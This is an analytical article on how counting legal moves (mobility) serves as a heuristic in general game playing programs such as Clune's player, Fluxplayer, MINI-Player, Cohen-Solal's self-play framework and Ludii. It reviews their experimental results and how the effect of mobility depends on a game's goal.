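The program also dropped mobility in a small six-player version of Chinese checkers, relying instead on how far its marbles still had to travel and how many had reached their goal.

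Control remained in the evaluation function for Racetrack Corridor, a game in which two players race along separate lanes and can place walls to block each other. White's control estimate rises when there are more walls in white's own lane, and Clune calls the function unintuitive. The estimate probably rises because black placed those walls and so has fewer wall moves left, which gives white a lead in legal moves even though the walls are in white's way. Control has a weight of only 0.271 in this game. When *T* is zero, an extra wall on the right side of white's lane adds about 1.2 points to white's score, while a one-step lead in the race adds about 7.3.

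### Trials of the whole model

Clune tested the evaluation functions by playing two versions of the program against each other. They were identical except that one used the new model and the other used a baseline called "early payoff", which scores an unfinished position by applying the payoff rules as if the game had just ended. The versions switched roles between games. In Chinese checkers, three players used each version.

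| Game | Model's average payoff | Early payoff's average | Part played by control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder checkers | 59 | 41 | Combined with payoff |
| Racetrack Corridor | 100 | 10 | Combined with payoff, at a low weight |
| Othello | 75 | 25 | None |
| Chess | 100 | 0 | The entire evaluation |
| Chinese checkers | 42 | 30 | None |

The model did better in all five games, but these results do not measure the value of mobility. Mobility did not contribute to the wins in Othello and Chinese checkers, because the evaluation functions for those games did not include control. The 100–0 result in chess came against a weak opponent that used early payoff, which barely distinguishes between unfinished chess positions and which Clune describes as poor in that game.

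Cylinder checkers comes closest to a test of mobility. Early payoff already counts pieces in that game, much as the model's payoff function does, so the main difference between the two versions is control. The model's lead of 59 to 41 suggests that giving kings extra credit for their moves helped. But Clune says only that each game was played "multiple times", so it is hard to know how much of the lead was luck. Repeating the matches without the control term would have given a clearer answer.

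Clune also points out that the project's programs finished first or second in three consecutive competitions. That is good evidence for the programs as a whole, but competition results also depend on search speed and the opponents.

Kuhlmann, Dresner and Stone had taken a different approach in 2006, giving each of several computers a single feature to maximise or minimise.

### Scoring closeness to the goal

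Fluxplayer, the program that won in 2006, estimates how fully a position satisfies the rules for winning and for ending the game (Schiffel and Thielscher, 2007, *Fluxplayer*). It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

Their example is a puzzle with three blocks, where block *a* must be on *b*, *b* must be on *c*, and *c* must be on the table. Ordinary logic gives 0 until all three conditions hold, so it doesn't measure progress. If a true condition instead counts as 0.9 and a false one as 0.1, and the program multiplies them, the result rises with each condition met, from 0.009 for one to 0.081 for two and 0.729 for all three.

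Multiplication gives too low a score when a goal has many conditions. Seven true conditions would give only about 0.48, which looks more false than true. Fluxplayer prevents this with a threshold that keeps every true statement above 0.5, and it uses a more flexible formula than multiplication. It can also give partial credit within a single condition. For example, if a piece has to reach a certain square, the score depends on how far the piece is from that square.

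Fluxplayer combines the goal with the rule for ending the game. If a position satisfies the goal condition, Fluxplayer scores the statement "the goal holds or the game is over". If not, it scores "the goal holds and the game is not over". The program therefore tries to finish the game when it is winning and to keep the game going otherwise.

This can produce a preference for mobility that nobody programmed. Suppose a game ends when the player to move has no legal move, and that player loses. The rules can state white's goal simply as "it is black's turn", because that identifies the winner once the game is over.

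On black's turn, white's goal condition holds, so Fluxplayer scores positions higher when they are closer to ending, where black has few moves. On white's turn the condition does not hold, so it scores positions higher when they are further from ending, where white has many moves. Fuzzy logic treats "white has a legal move" as an "or" over white's possible moves, so its truth value rises as more of them become available, up to a maximum of 1.

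If the goal is reversed, so that the player who cannot move wins, the same formula would score a position higher when Fluxplayer has fewer moves and its opponent has more. Clune's control term would be the same in both games.

A drawback of this dependence on the goal is that Fluxplayer plays some kinds of games better than others. Schiffel and Thielscher examined more than 400 matches from the 2006 competition, grouping the games by kind of goal. Fluxplayer did better than its own average when the goal was a specific arrangement or when partial success earned a partial payoff. It was also far ahead of its opponents when the goal involved a quantity, such as collecting a certain number of items.

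Fluxplayer did poorly in games with "nondescript" goals, such as "It is black's turn", whose conditions are equally true in all positions at the same search depth. Many of those games end when there are no legal moves left, so Fluxplayer got a mobility heuristic from the ending rule, but its results were still poor. The comparison is rough, because the groups overlap and the games differ in other ways, but it suggests that mobility is a weak substitute for an informative goal.

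*Knowledge-Based General Game Playing* (Schiffel, 2011) still argued that programs should work out this kind of knowledge from the rules, although simulation-based programs seemed to be winning most competitions by then. Schiffel saw support for his view in one of those programs, CadiaPlayer, because its programmers had begun adding heuristics to guide the simulations.

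## Mobility in simulated games and in self-play training

MINI-Player, from Warsaw University of Technology, uses mobility to choose moves during playouts. During a match, it also checks whether doing so earns better payoffs, which Clune's method never did. In the 2012 competition, it won four of its seven preliminary games and reached the final phase. *Self-Adaptation of Playing Strategies in General Game Playing* (Świechowski and Mańdziuk, 2013) explains how the program works and reports tests of it.

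### Counting moves inside a playout

When the mobility strategy guides a playout, MINI-Player takes each move it could make, works out the next position and counts every player's legal moves there. It then picks the move with the highest value of

(*M*₀ − *M*₁) + (*M*₀ − *M*₂) + …

where *M*₀ is its own number of moves and *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on are its opponents'. With one opponent, this is relative mobility. With more, the program's own moves count once for each opponent. If it has 10 moves and two opponents have 6 and 7, the score is 4 + 3 = 7, while Clune's control would be negative, because it subtracts the opponents' total of 13 from 10.

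Counting moves is slow. From a position with 30 legal moves, a program generates one new position to make a random move, but to choose a move by mobility it generates all 30 and lists the legal moves in each. This leaves less time for other playouts, so MINI-Player counts moves only for the first six steps of a playout and then plays randomly. Świechowski and Mańdziuk chose the limit of six after preliminary tests.

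In turn-taking games, a program's only legal move right after its own turn is GDL's dummy move, *noop*. The score then depends entirely on the opponent's replies, and Świechowski and Mańdziuk describe no correction for this. The strategy they call mobility is therefore probably inverse mobility in most two-player games.

When the program chooses its move in the match, it determines whose turn would come next by counting the legal moves it would have. If it would have only one, it treats the choice as the opponent's and values the position by the worst reply. If all the choices would be its own, it values the position by the best one.

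### Why following the rule at every step did worse

Even in those first six steps, MINI-Player follows the mobility rule only with a certain probability and otherwise moves at random. To find a good probability, Świechowski and Mańdziuk had the program play Othello against a plain UCT program with random playouts, in 300 matches at each setting. These are some of the results:

| How often the program followed the rule | Score (%) |
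|---|---|
| 20% | 54 |
| 40% | 56 |
| 50% | 68 |
| 60% | 74 |
| 70% | 81 |
| 85% | 85 |
| 90% | 79 |
| 100% | 68 |

The margin of error is about 4 points, so the exact peak is uncertain, but the fall from 85% to 68% is much too large to be due to chance.

The average payoff of many playouts is only informative if the playouts differ. A program that always takes the move with the best count makes the same choice every time it reaches a given position, apart from ties. If that move gives away a corner, every playout through the position repeats the mistake, and running more playouts won't correct the average. If the program follows the count only 85% of the time, about one choice in seven is random, so it also samples the alternatives.

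Other strategies showed the same pattern. In the game Farming Quandries, a strategy that seeks unfamiliar positions scored 62% when the program used it at 80% of steps, but only 35% when it used it at every step. In Connect-4, the score of a strategy that repeats moves with good past results fell from 67% to 44%.

Othello is a best case for mobility, because Świechowski and Mańdziuk first looked for a game that suited each strategy and then tuned the strategy on it. Clune's program found no mobility term for Othello, but the two results are compatible, because MINI-Player counts the moves again in each position and can use an advantage that lasts only a turn or two.

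### Dividing playouts among six strategies

Mobility is one of six strategies that MINI-Player can use in a playout:

- *Random* picks any legal move.
- *Mobility* uses the formula above.
- *Approximate goal evaluation* favours positions that meet more of the conditions for the highest payoff, an idea taken from Fluxplayer.
- *Statistical symbols counting* uses random games to learn which pieces or other symbols are more common in wins than in losses.
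- *Exploration* favours positions unlike the last few.
- *History heuristic* favours moves that have done well in earlier playouts, whatever the position.

The program uses one strategy for its own moves throughout a playout, and always simulates its opponents with the history heuristic. It then adds the payoff to that strategy's record. For the next playout it picks the strategy with the highest value of

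average payoff + 5 · √( ln *n* / *T* )

where *n* is the number of playouts so far and *T* is the number that used the strategy. This is the UCT rule with strategies in place of moves.

Świechowski and Mańdziuk also tried a simpler method, which ranks the strategies by average payoff and gives them 22, 11, 7, 4, 2 and 1 of the next 47 playouts. In a sample game of checkers, both methods gave about half of the first 20,000 playouts to the best strategy and about 5% to the worst.

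With either method, how much mobility matters depends on the goal. If someone reversed the payoffs and the mobility strategy began to lose playouts, the program would use it less. But the program could not switch to preferring fewer moves, because none of the six strategies does that.

A strategy's average payoff is also an imperfect guide to its usefulness, because it measures how often the strategy beats simulated opponents, not how well its playouts help the program tell good moves from bad ones. Świechowski and Mańdziuk acknowledge that strategies that do well in simulations don't always improve play. The full program lost to a plain version of itself in Pentago and Pilgrimage, two of the nine games they tested.

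### Nine competition games

The table shows the average payoffs of mobility playouts, random playouts and the best of the six strategies just before the first move of each game. The games where mobility gained most over random come first.

| Game | Mobility | Random | Best strategy | Mobility's rank out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 64.1 | 48.8 | Symbols counting, 78.5 | 4th |
| Free for All | 58.5 | 52.4 | Exploration, 94.5 | 5th |
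| Connect-4 | 55.0 | 54.6 | History, 80.6 | 4th |
| Pilgrimage | 0.3 | 0.1 | Exploration, 0.9 | 3rd |
| Farming Quandries | 0.9 | 1.0 | Exploration, 37.2 | 6th |
| Nine-board tic-tac-toe | 49.7 | 51.3 | Goal evaluation, 71.8 | 3rd |
| Cephalopod Micro | 44.3 | 49.1 | History, 57.9 | 3rd |
| Suicide Connect-4 | 49.0 | 54.1 | History, 59.2 | 5th |
| Pentago | 43.1 | 48.9 | Goal evaluation, 75.7 | 6th |

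Mobility never came first or second. It beat random playouts in four games and did worse in five. Its overall average was 40.5, against 40.0 for random playouts, but without checkers it would trail them, 37.6 to 38.9.

Some of the smaller gaps may well be noise. The legal moves in Connect-4 are the columns that still have room, so early in the game nearly every choice leaves the same number of moves, and the mobility heuristic can barely distinguish between them. It accordingly scored about the same as random play. In suicide Connect-4, where completing a line loses, it scored five points below random, although it should have had just as little effect on the choice of moves.

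MINI-Player as a whole did much better than its mobility strategy. A plain version with ordinary UCT and the history heuristic beat CadiaPlayer in one of the nine games. The full version beat it in five, over 270 matches per game, and scored 28% higher on average than the plain version. A version with the mixture of strategies but the ordinary way of choosing the final move also beat CadiaPlayer in five games, so most of the gain came from the mixture.

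Świechowski and Mańdziuk did not test the mixture without mobility, but they did test a version that tried all six strategies before the match and then used only the best one. Mobility was not the best in any of the nine games, so this version presumably played most or all of its matches without it. It scored 49% on average against the full program, and 58% in checkers, where mobility had looked most useful. The comparison is rough because this version also lacked four other strategies, but it suggests that mobility was not a large part of the program's strength.

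### Puzzles

Single-player games better isolate the effect of a player's own mobility, because there is no opponent to restrict and no waiting for a turn. In *Specialization of a UCT-based General Game Playing Program to Single-Player Games*, Świechowski, Mańdziuk and Ong (2015) adapted MINI-Player to these games. They found mobility ineffective in preliminary experiments and dropped it from the new version, which combined random playouts with six variants of exploration.

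The 8-puzzle shows how the mobility heuristic can fail. It has eight numbered tiles and one empty square on a three-by-three board, and the player slides a neighbouring tile into the empty square. There are four legal moves when the empty square is in the centre, three when it is at the middle of an edge and two when it is in a corner. If it starts in the centre, any move takes it to the middle of an edge. The heuristic then prefers the centre, with four moves, to a corner, with two, so a program that always followed it would keep undoing its own moves. Exploration avoids this loop by comparing each possible next position with the last four, six or eight positions and choosing the one that differs most from whichever of them it most resembles.

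Dividing playouts by average payoff also works poorly in puzzles. Thousands of playouts may score zero before one reaches even a partial solution. Until then, all the strategies have the same average payoff, so the program spreads its playouts evenly over good and bad ones.

To compare the strategies, Świechowski and colleagues ran a version with all of them on ten puzzles, 100 times each, and recorded which strategy had found the best score. After ten minutes, mobility had found it in 55 of the 1,000 runs, random play in 25, approximate goal evaluation in 106, and each variant of exploration in 115 on average. Mobility therefore helped somewhat, but it found the best score only about half as often as a variant of exploration. However, the strategies shared a search tree, so one could start from a promising position that another had found.

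Using every strategy also took longer. After one minute on the 8-puzzle, the exploration version averaged 99 out of 100 and the version with all the strategies scored 0. Two minutes later their scores were level. In full matches with the longest time limits, the specialised program averaged 87.9 over the ten puzzles, against 76.5 for ordinary MINI-Player. The specialised program differed in several ways besides dropping mobility. For example, it rated a move by the best result the move had led to, since in a puzzle the program can repeat a solution once it has found one.

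### Mobility as a training target

A program with days to prepare can learn its evaluation function by playing against itself. After each game, it adjusts a neural network to bring the network's scores for positions closer to the values given by the search and the final result. Usually the final result is worth 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*, Quentin Cohen-Solal replaces these three values with more detailed ones, which he calls reinforcement heuristics. They must still rank every win above every draw and every draw above every loss.

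Cumulative mobility, the ratio of the two players' average move counts, is one of them. It therefore tests a narrower idea than the other heuristics in this field, which is whether a program learns better if it regards a win with more moves than the opponent as a better win. Cohen-Solal compared it with these targets:

- *classic*, the usual 1, 0 and −1;
- *depth*, which values quick wins and slow losses, in an additive and a multiplicative version;
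- *score*, the final margin in games that have one;
- *presence*, the difference in the number of pieces.

For each target and game, Cohen-Solal trained a program for 48 hours, searching for two seconds per move. The search repeatedly followed the line the program currently rated best to the end of the game, which provided final results to learn from. Cohen-Solal ran the experiment 48 times, then had the trained networks for each game play one another while looking only one move ahead. Each percentage below comes from at least 4,608 matches and has a margin of error of about one point.

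| Game | Classic | Mobility | Better depth target | Score | Presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surakarta | 33.5 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 68.9 | same as score |
| Amazons | 36.8 | 49.0 | 60.0 | 67.9 | – |
| Clobber | 43.7 | 53.5 | 49.8 | – | – |
| Breakthrough | 39.0 | 43.9 | 69.5 | – | 48.5 |
| Lines of Action | 50.9 | 53.7 | 57.1 | – | 44.0 |
| Santorini | 42.7 | 43.3 | 59.7 | – | – |
| Othello | 49.8 | 18.5 | 50.1 | 70.6 | same as score |

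The study also included Hex and Outer Open Gomoku, but Cohen-Solal left mobility out for those two games, considering it of no interest. In both, players fill one empty cell per turn, so the number of available moves depends almost entirely on how many turns have been played.

Mobility did better than the classic target in six of the seven games, although its lead in Santorini is within the margin of error. It beat both depth targets only in Surakarta and Clobber. Cohen-Solal describes it as just ahead in both games, which fits its 3.7-point lead in Clobber but not its 12.5-point lead in Surakarta.

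Mobility beat every other target only in Clobber, which a player wins by making the last move. In Surakarta, the aim is to capture all the opponent's pieces. A player with more pieces will usually have more moves, so mobility probably helped as an indirect count of pieces. The score target, which counts them directly, did better. In Amazons, the score is the number of squares that the winner's pieces can still reach at the end, so the score target, which did best, also measured room to move, but in the final position.

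Across all its games, mobility averaged 45.4%, compared with 54.9% for additive depth and 50.4% for multiplicative depth. These averages aren't quite a fair comparison, because the depth targets were also tested on Hex and Gomoku, where one or both did very well. On the seven games they share, multiplicative depth averaged 45.5%, about the same as mobility, while additive depth still led with 55.2% and the classic target averaged 42.3%.

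Mobility helped MINI-Player in Othello, but programs trained with mobility as the target won only 18.5% of the time there, far less than those trained with the classic target. Cohen-Solal does not explain this. Part of the reason may be that cumulative mobility penalizes some losses very lightly. If a player has three times as many moves as the opponent, a win scores 3 and a loss only about −0.33, so a position that leads equally often to each has an average value of 1.33. A certain win with equal mobility scores 1, so a network that learns average values would rate it below the uncertain position. Cohen-Solal's training search always prefers a win that it has proved, but it can seldom prove one until near the end of the game.

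The target also depends on moves that are not in the network's input. Two games can reach the same position by different routes with different average move counts, so the network will get different target values for identical boards. Both faults affect every game in the table, so they can't by themselves explain why Othello did so much worse than the others.

MINI-Player avoids both problems because it uses mobility only to choose moves. It records the actual payoff when the playout ends, so a playout in which the player had many available moves but lost still counts as a loss.

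### Later self-play programs and proof search

Mobility has not become a standard target in later programs. *Learning to Play Stochastic Two-player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2023), which extends the method to games of chance, names score and depth as the best general targets from the earlier study. *Minibal* (2026) used the same framework for seven games, with the total value of the pieces as the target in chess, Xiangqi and international draughts, and a version of depth in the other four.

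The framework, now called Athénan, won 11 gold medals at the 2024 Computer Olympiad and 16 the year before, according to Cohen-Solal (2025) in *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games*. He also compared search algorithms on 22 games, using Athénan's learned evaluation functions for the algorithms that need one. Monte Carlo tree search did significantly worse than the minimax methods in every game, both with random playouts and with the learned functions. Cohen-Solal is assessing his own program, but the medals are independent evidence of its strength. They are weaker evidence about general game playing as its competition defined it, where a program had minutes to prepare and could not train a network for two days.

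Move counts are still useful in searches that try to prove a win. *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) combines playouts with proof numbers, which estimate how many more positions the program must show are won to complete the proof. When the opponent is to move, the program must have an answer to every legal reply. It can therefore start the proof number at the number of replies, so that a position with 3 replies looks easier to prove than one with 30. This steers the search towards positions where the opponent has few moves, as inverse mobility does, but because there is less to prove. After examining the replies, the search replaces the initial count with what it has found.

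## Mobility measured across 695 games

Clune's trials covered five games, MINI-Player's covered nine, and those of Cohen-Solal's mobility target covered seven. In a 2021 paper for the IEEE Conference on Games, Stephenson and colleagues tested mobility on 695 games from Ludii's library. They ultimately wanted to predict from a game's rules which heuristic would suit it, so they first had to measure how well each heuristic worked.

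The library includes games from every inhabited continent, ranging from ancient Egyptian race games to modern abstract strategy games (Savary–Kerneïs, 2026, *Game-Specific vs. Generalized MCTS Approaches*). It has since grown to more than 1,400 games. About 77% are turn-based two-player games without chance or hidden information. The rest include dice games such as backgammon and games for more than two players, such as six-player Chinese checkers.

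Ludii's heuristics descend from those of an earlier system, Ludi (2009), Cameron Browne's program for inventing board games and evaluating them through self-play. The features that would matter in a newly invented game weren't known in advance, so Ludi scored positions with a set of general-purpose "advisors", each measuring one thing. *General Board Game Concepts* (Piette, Stephenson and colleagues, 2021) mentions that Ludii also takes its name from this predecessor.

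### How the programs chose their moves

All the programs in the study used alpha-beta search to a depth of two moves, normally one by each side. Alpha-beta search reaches the same result as minimax but skips branches that cannot affect it. If one move guarantees a score of 7, and the first reply it checks to another move brings the score down to 5, the program can reject that other move without checking the remaining replies.

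When the search stopped at an unfinished position, a single heuristic scored it. Stephenson and colleagues tested each heuristic with both a positive and a negative weight, against opponents that used the other heuristics. A program that scored positions higher for having more moves might therefore play against one that scored them higher for having more pieces, or for having fewer.

They also included a constant heuristic, which gives every unfinished position the same score. Its win rate is a baseline that indicates how well a two-move search plays without any knowledge of what makes a position good.

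Searching two moves ahead changes which moves score best on mobility. On the three-by-three board used earlier, White has pieces on a3 and b1, and Black has pieces on a1 and c1. Moving from a3 to b3 would give White eight moves if it could move again at once, while moving from a3 to b2 would give it seven. But Black moves next, and White will then have seven moves after either b3 or b2, whatever Black replies, so a two-move search rates them equally. White's other four moves guarantee it between three and six.

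The negatively weighted version of the program scores positions higher when White has fewer moves, and it models Black as trying to give White more. It would move either piece to a2, since White then has at most five moves after any reply. Both versions may model Black incorrectly, since Black's actual heuristic could be something else, such as getting pieces to the centre.

### The win rates

The table shows average win rates over the 695 games, with the difference from the constant heuristic in percentage points. Influence counts the distinct squares a player can move to, and material counts pieces.

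| Heuristic | Positive weight (%) | Difference | Negative weight (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 62.09 | +13.57 | 39.88 | −8.64 |
| Mobility | 57.75 | +9.23 | 43.58 | −4.94 |
| Influence | 57.59 | +9.07 | 44.70 | −3.82 |
| Constant | 48.52 | – | – | – |

Preferring more moves was clearly better on average than having no preference, and preferring fewer was worse. The gain is much larger than in MINI-Player's nine games, where mobility playouts averaged only half a point more than random ones. But the two tests also used mobility differently. In Ludii the heuristic chose the actual moves, while MINI-Player's figures come from simulated games in which mobility guided only some moves.

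Mobility and influence have almost the same average, so counting destinations instead of moves made little difference overall. Counting pieces did better than either.

Preferring more moves scored about nine points above the constant, and preferring fewer scored about five below it. Choosing the sign of the mobility weight at random would therefore have averaged 50.7%, about two points above the constant. Perhaps almost any steady preference is better than moving aimlessly.

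### Why the average is not a share of games

A win rate of 57.75% does not mean that mobility helps in 57.75% of games. It is an average over games in which mobility may have done very well, very badly or about as well as the constant. Two invented examples show how much this leaves open:

- If mobility won 60% of its matches in 95% of the games and 15% in the rest, its average would be 57.75%. It would help in nearly every game.
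- If it won 90% in a quarter of the games and 47% in the rest, its average would also be 57.75%. In three quarters of the games it would then do slightly worse than the constant's average.

The reported figures show only that positive mobility did better than negative mobility in between 14% and 98% of the games. Positive mobility's average is 14.17 points higher, and its lead in any one game cannot exceed 100 points, so it must have done better in at least 14.17% of the games, or 99 of them. Negative mobility was the best of all the heuristics in 13 games, so positive mobility can have done better in at most 682.

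The comparison with the constant is no more informative. Mobility's average lead of 9.23 points means that it did better in at least 65 games, but it could have done better in all of them.

The study's data are public on GitHub, in the repository Ludeme/HeuristicPrediction. No count has been found of the games in which positive mobility beat either its negative version or the constant. Such a count would be better evidence of how often mobility helps than any of the averages.

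Stephenson and colleagues report that positive mobility was the sole best heuristic in 65 games (9.4%) and negative mobility in 13 (1.9%). In these 78 games, preferring more moves was therefore best five times as often as preferring fewer. But these games are a selected minority, and the ratio may differ in the other 617.

Mobility may also have helped in games outside the 9.4% where it came first, because a heuristic can do far better than the constant and still come second. Mobility is especially likely to lose first place to influence, which ranks positions in much the same way. Where both do well, a few lucky wins can decide which comes first.

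### Weak opponents and missing measurements

Some opponents used heuristics that Stephenson and colleagues had reversed. A program that tries to lose its pieces is usually easy to beat, and the three reversed heuristics in the table won 43% of their matches on average, compared with 59% for their positive versions. If half of mobility's opponents used reversed heuristics, mobility could have reached 57.75% by winning 70.5% of its matches against those and only 45% against the rest.

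Comparing mobility with the constant removes part of this problem, since the constant also faced reversed opponents and won only 48.52%. Mobility's nine-point lead is therefore better evidence than its winning more than half its matches. But the size of the lead still depends on the mix of opponents. Mobility might do better against reversed opponents than the constant does, yet have little advantage over a program with a sensible plan.

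Stephenson and colleagues gave a heuristic the constant's score in games where it did not apply, which affects the comparison between mobility and more specialised measures. Line completion, for example, measures how close a player is to completing a line, so it does not apply in games without lines. A heuristic that applied in a fifth of the games and won 70% there would average only about 53% overall. Mobility could rank above it while being much less useful in the games the specialised heuristic was meant for.

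A program can compute mobility in almost any game, but in some, such as Hex, the number of moves is the same whatever the player does. In those games, mobility should do about as well as the constant, which lowers its average. If 30% of the games were like this, mobility would have to win about 62% in the others to average 57.75%. The average therefore probably understates how much mobility matters in games where a player can gain or lose moves.

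### Many versions of the same game

Ludii lists related games separately, so the results for the 695 games are not independent. If mobility works in one kind of draughts, it will probably also work in another with the same capture rules and a slightly different board.

A rough calculation suggests that this alone does not explain the result. If mobility's lead over the constant typically varies by 25 points from game to game, the margin of error on the average lead would be about two points for 695 independent games. It would be about five points if the games formed 100 equal-sized families whose members all gave identical results. The measured lead is nine points, which is larger than either margin.

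A harder problem is which games the average represents. If one family has 40 entries and another has two, the first counts 20 times as much. The imbalance may come from how many variants people invented, or how many somebody added to Ludii. Savary–Kerneïs reports that the library contains more than two million versions if every optional ruleset counts as a game. An average over those versions could be very different, because a game with many adjustable rules would outweigh hundreds of games with none.

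Averaging within each family first, and then across families, would keep large families from dominating, but someone would still have to decide where one family ends and the next begins. Any such collection also may not represent goals in general, because people mostly keep and record games they enjoy playing.

### Is mobility just a count of pieces?

Material had the highest win rate in the table, and it often overlaps with mobility. Piette and colleagues note that games with larger boards and more pieces typically have a greater branching factor, the number of moves available in a position. Within a single game, such as chess or Surakarta, a player with more pieces also tends to have more moves.

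A two-move search increases the overlap between mobility and piece count. Suppose a chess program that counts only its own moves considers a move that exposes its queen to capture. The search includes the capture, which would leave the program with far fewer moves, so it will usually keep the queen safe. It plays much as if it had been programmed to value queens. In games with captures, then, some of mobility's wins must be ones that counting pieces would also have produced.

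This cannot be the whole explanation, because mobility did better than counting pieces in the 65 games where it was the sole best heuristic. Some of those results may be due to luck, but in some games counting pieces could not have helped. In Amazons, for example, players never capture queens, so both sides always have the same number of them, while counting moves measures something close to the goal.

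Piette and colleagues describe labels in Ludii that could help to separate the two effects. Ludii can label games with 428 "concepts", such as whether they involve captures, and the paper lists some of these labels for 12 well-known games. Backgammon, chess, Go, Oware, shogi and Xiangqi have captures, while Amazons, Chinese checkers, Havannah, Hex, Snakes and Ladders, and tic-tac-toe do not. If mobility were mainly an indirect count of pieces, it should help mostly in the games with captures.

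That comparison would need care because four of the six games without captures are poor tests of mobility for other reasons. In Havannah, Hex and tic-tac-toe, the number of available moves depends almost entirely on how many turns have been played, and in Snakes and Ladders the dice determine every move. A low average for games without captures could therefore mean only that players in many of them have no way to gain moves.

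A more direct test would match a program that uses material alone against one that uses both material and mobility. The 2021 study tested its heuristics one at a time, so it cannot show how much mobility adds to a count of pieces. According to *Automatic Generation of Board Game Manuals* (2021), many Ludii games do combine several weighted heuristics, including material and mobility. The game's designer can set them by hand, or the software can tune them automatically. The paper describes how to turn the weights into short strategy advice for human players, using chess as an example. The quality of that advice depends on the weights, and a positive weight for mobility would not by itself show that more moves help when the pieces are level.

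### What deeper search might change

A two-move search is very shallow. A chess program that searches only that far can find the opponent's capture of its knight, but not its own recapture. It would therefore avoid some good exchanges, whether it counts moves or pieces. A third move of search would fix many of these mistakes, though the two heuristics might not benefit equally.

Unless the program works out both players' moves at every depth, a simple count of legal moves switches from the program's own moves at depth two to the opponent's at depth three. A change in mobility's win rate could come from this switch rather than from searching deeper.

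Some games do not fit the pattern even at depth two. In Amazons, Ludii splits a turn into two moves, moving a queen and shooting an arrow. A two-move search from the start of a turn therefore ends with the opponent about to move. If the program has already moved its queen, the search covers its arrow and the opponent's queen move, and it is still the opponent's turn. A simple count of the legal moves at the end of the search would therefore always count the opponent's moves.

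Deeper search also takes much more computing time over hundreds of games, even though alpha-beta search skips many branches. RogerCooper (2019), in *Ludii vs. Zillions*, a thread on the Ludii forum, reports a chess game at five seconds a move between an early version of Ludii and Zillions of Games, an older general game program. Ludii's alpha-beta player searched three moves ahead, while Zillions averaged eight and won in 18 moves. This was only one game, and Zillions is highly optimised for chess-like games, according to a reply in the thread. Still, the result suggests that a depth of two was not far below what Ludii could then manage in a game as complex as chess.

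It is hard to predict whether mobility's advantage would grow or shrink with search depth. A program that searches deeper can detect that a piece is about to be trapped, so it has less need of a heuristic that warns against losing mobility. But it would also count moves in positions where more of the immediate captures had already happened, and those counts might better predict what follows.

Later Ludii studies used larger samples but addressed different questions. *Towards a Characterisation of Monte-Carlo Tree Search Performance in Different Games* (2024) covers 268,386 plays by 61 programs in 1,494 games. Its programs had one second per move, which in a typical game allows many more simulations than the number of positions examined by a two-move search. The study left out game-specific heuristics, so it has no separate result for mobility. Savary–Kerneïs likewise compares versions of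 Monte Carlo tree search in hundreds of Ludii games.

Ludii Portal's *References* page lists the Ludii team's own publications up to 2023, and none of the titles suggests a repeat of the 2021 test with deeper search, though others may have run one since. A useful repeat would play mobility directly against the constant in each game, at both odd and even depths, and report how many games each did better in.

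## Goals under which more moves help, do nothing or hurt

Counting moves works in some games and fails in others, and an average over 695 games does not explain why. The goal must be part of the explanation, because two games can have identical rules for moving and differ only in how a player wins.

### One game with two goals

In one game, each player owns some private cells and fills one of them on each turn. Left owns three cells, Right owns two, and Left moves first. When Left fills its third cell, Right has already filled both of its own and cannot move. Left therefore wins if the rule is that a player who cannot move loses, and loses if the rule is that such a player wins.

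Mathematicians call the first goal normal play and the second misère play. If Left has *a* cells, Right has *b* and Left moves first, Left wins in normal play when *a* > *b* and in misère play when *a* ≤ *b*. Relative mobility, *a* − *b*, therefore always predicts the winner under both goals, but a positive value means Left wins in normal play and loses in misère play.

So far Left has had no real choice, because it has the same number of cells left whichever one it fills. Suppose Left may give up its third cell before play starts. A program that prefers more moves will keep the cell under either goal, which wins in normal play but loses in misère play. Giving up the cell has the opposite result under each goal.

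Most games people play are less clear-cut. The table sorts some of them by how counting moves relates to winning.

| Effect of preferring more moves | Examples | How a player wins | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps directly | Amazons, Clobber, Domineering | Leave the opponent without a move | Training trials in Amazons and Clobber |
| Helps indirectly | Chess, Surakarta | Checkmate the king; capture every piece | Statistics from chess games, training trials in Surakarta |
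| Does nothing | Hex, tic-tac-toe | Connect two sides; complete a line | Follows from the rules |
| Misleads | Breakthrough, Chinese checkers | Get across the board first | Mostly argument |
| Hurts | Misère Domineering, give-away checkers | Run out of moves; in give-away checkers, running out of pieces also wins | Argument, with no direct test of mobility found |

A game can belong in more than one row. In checkers, a player with no legal move loses, so blocking all the opponent's pieces wins directly. Extra pieces also bring extra moves, which helps indirectly, but compulsory captures can make the move count misleading.

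### Games that a player loses by running out of moves

In Domineering, for example, one player places dominoes vertically on a grid, the other places them horizontally, and whoever cannot place one loses. A good move often uses up space the opponent needed while leaving space only the player making it can use.

Even in these games, the number of legal moves a player has now can differ from the number of turns they have left. Late in a game of Amazons, the arrows often wall the queens into separate regions that only one player can use. A queen at the end of a straight corridor with seven empty squares can move to any of them, and it can last seven turns by moving one square at a time and shooting its arrow back at the square it has just left. A queen in the corner of an otherwise empty three-by-three room can move to only six squares, but it can last eight turns by the same method. A program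 that counts the squares a queen can reach in one move rates the corridor higher, although the queen can last longer in the room.

In Clobber, a player moves a piece onto a neighbouring enemy piece, which is removed from the board. Each pair of neighbouring enemies therefore gives each player one move, so both players always have the same number of moves and relative mobility is zero. Mobility was still the best training target for Clobber in *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*. That target compares the players' average move counts on their own turns, which can differ because the board changes between turns. Its narrow lead is therefore weaker evidence that an advantage in moves over the opponent helps directly than the goal of the game would suggest.

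### Strong pieces that bring many moves

In chess, a player with many moves usually also has strong pieces, which help to win, but having many moves does not by itself win the game.

A program that learns from its results can give mobility too much weight. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Temporal Difference Learning* page quotes a programmer whose learning method kept raising the weight on mobility to "ridiculous values". The losing side usually had fewer moves, but only because it was already a piece down.

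Inverse mobility can also go wrong in chess, because the opponent has zero legal moves both in checkmate, which is a win, and in stalemate, which is a draw. Suppose it is Black's turn with only a king on a8, and White has a queen on b6 and a king far away. Black has no legal move, but the game is a draw because the queen is not attacking the black king.

### Games where the count never differs

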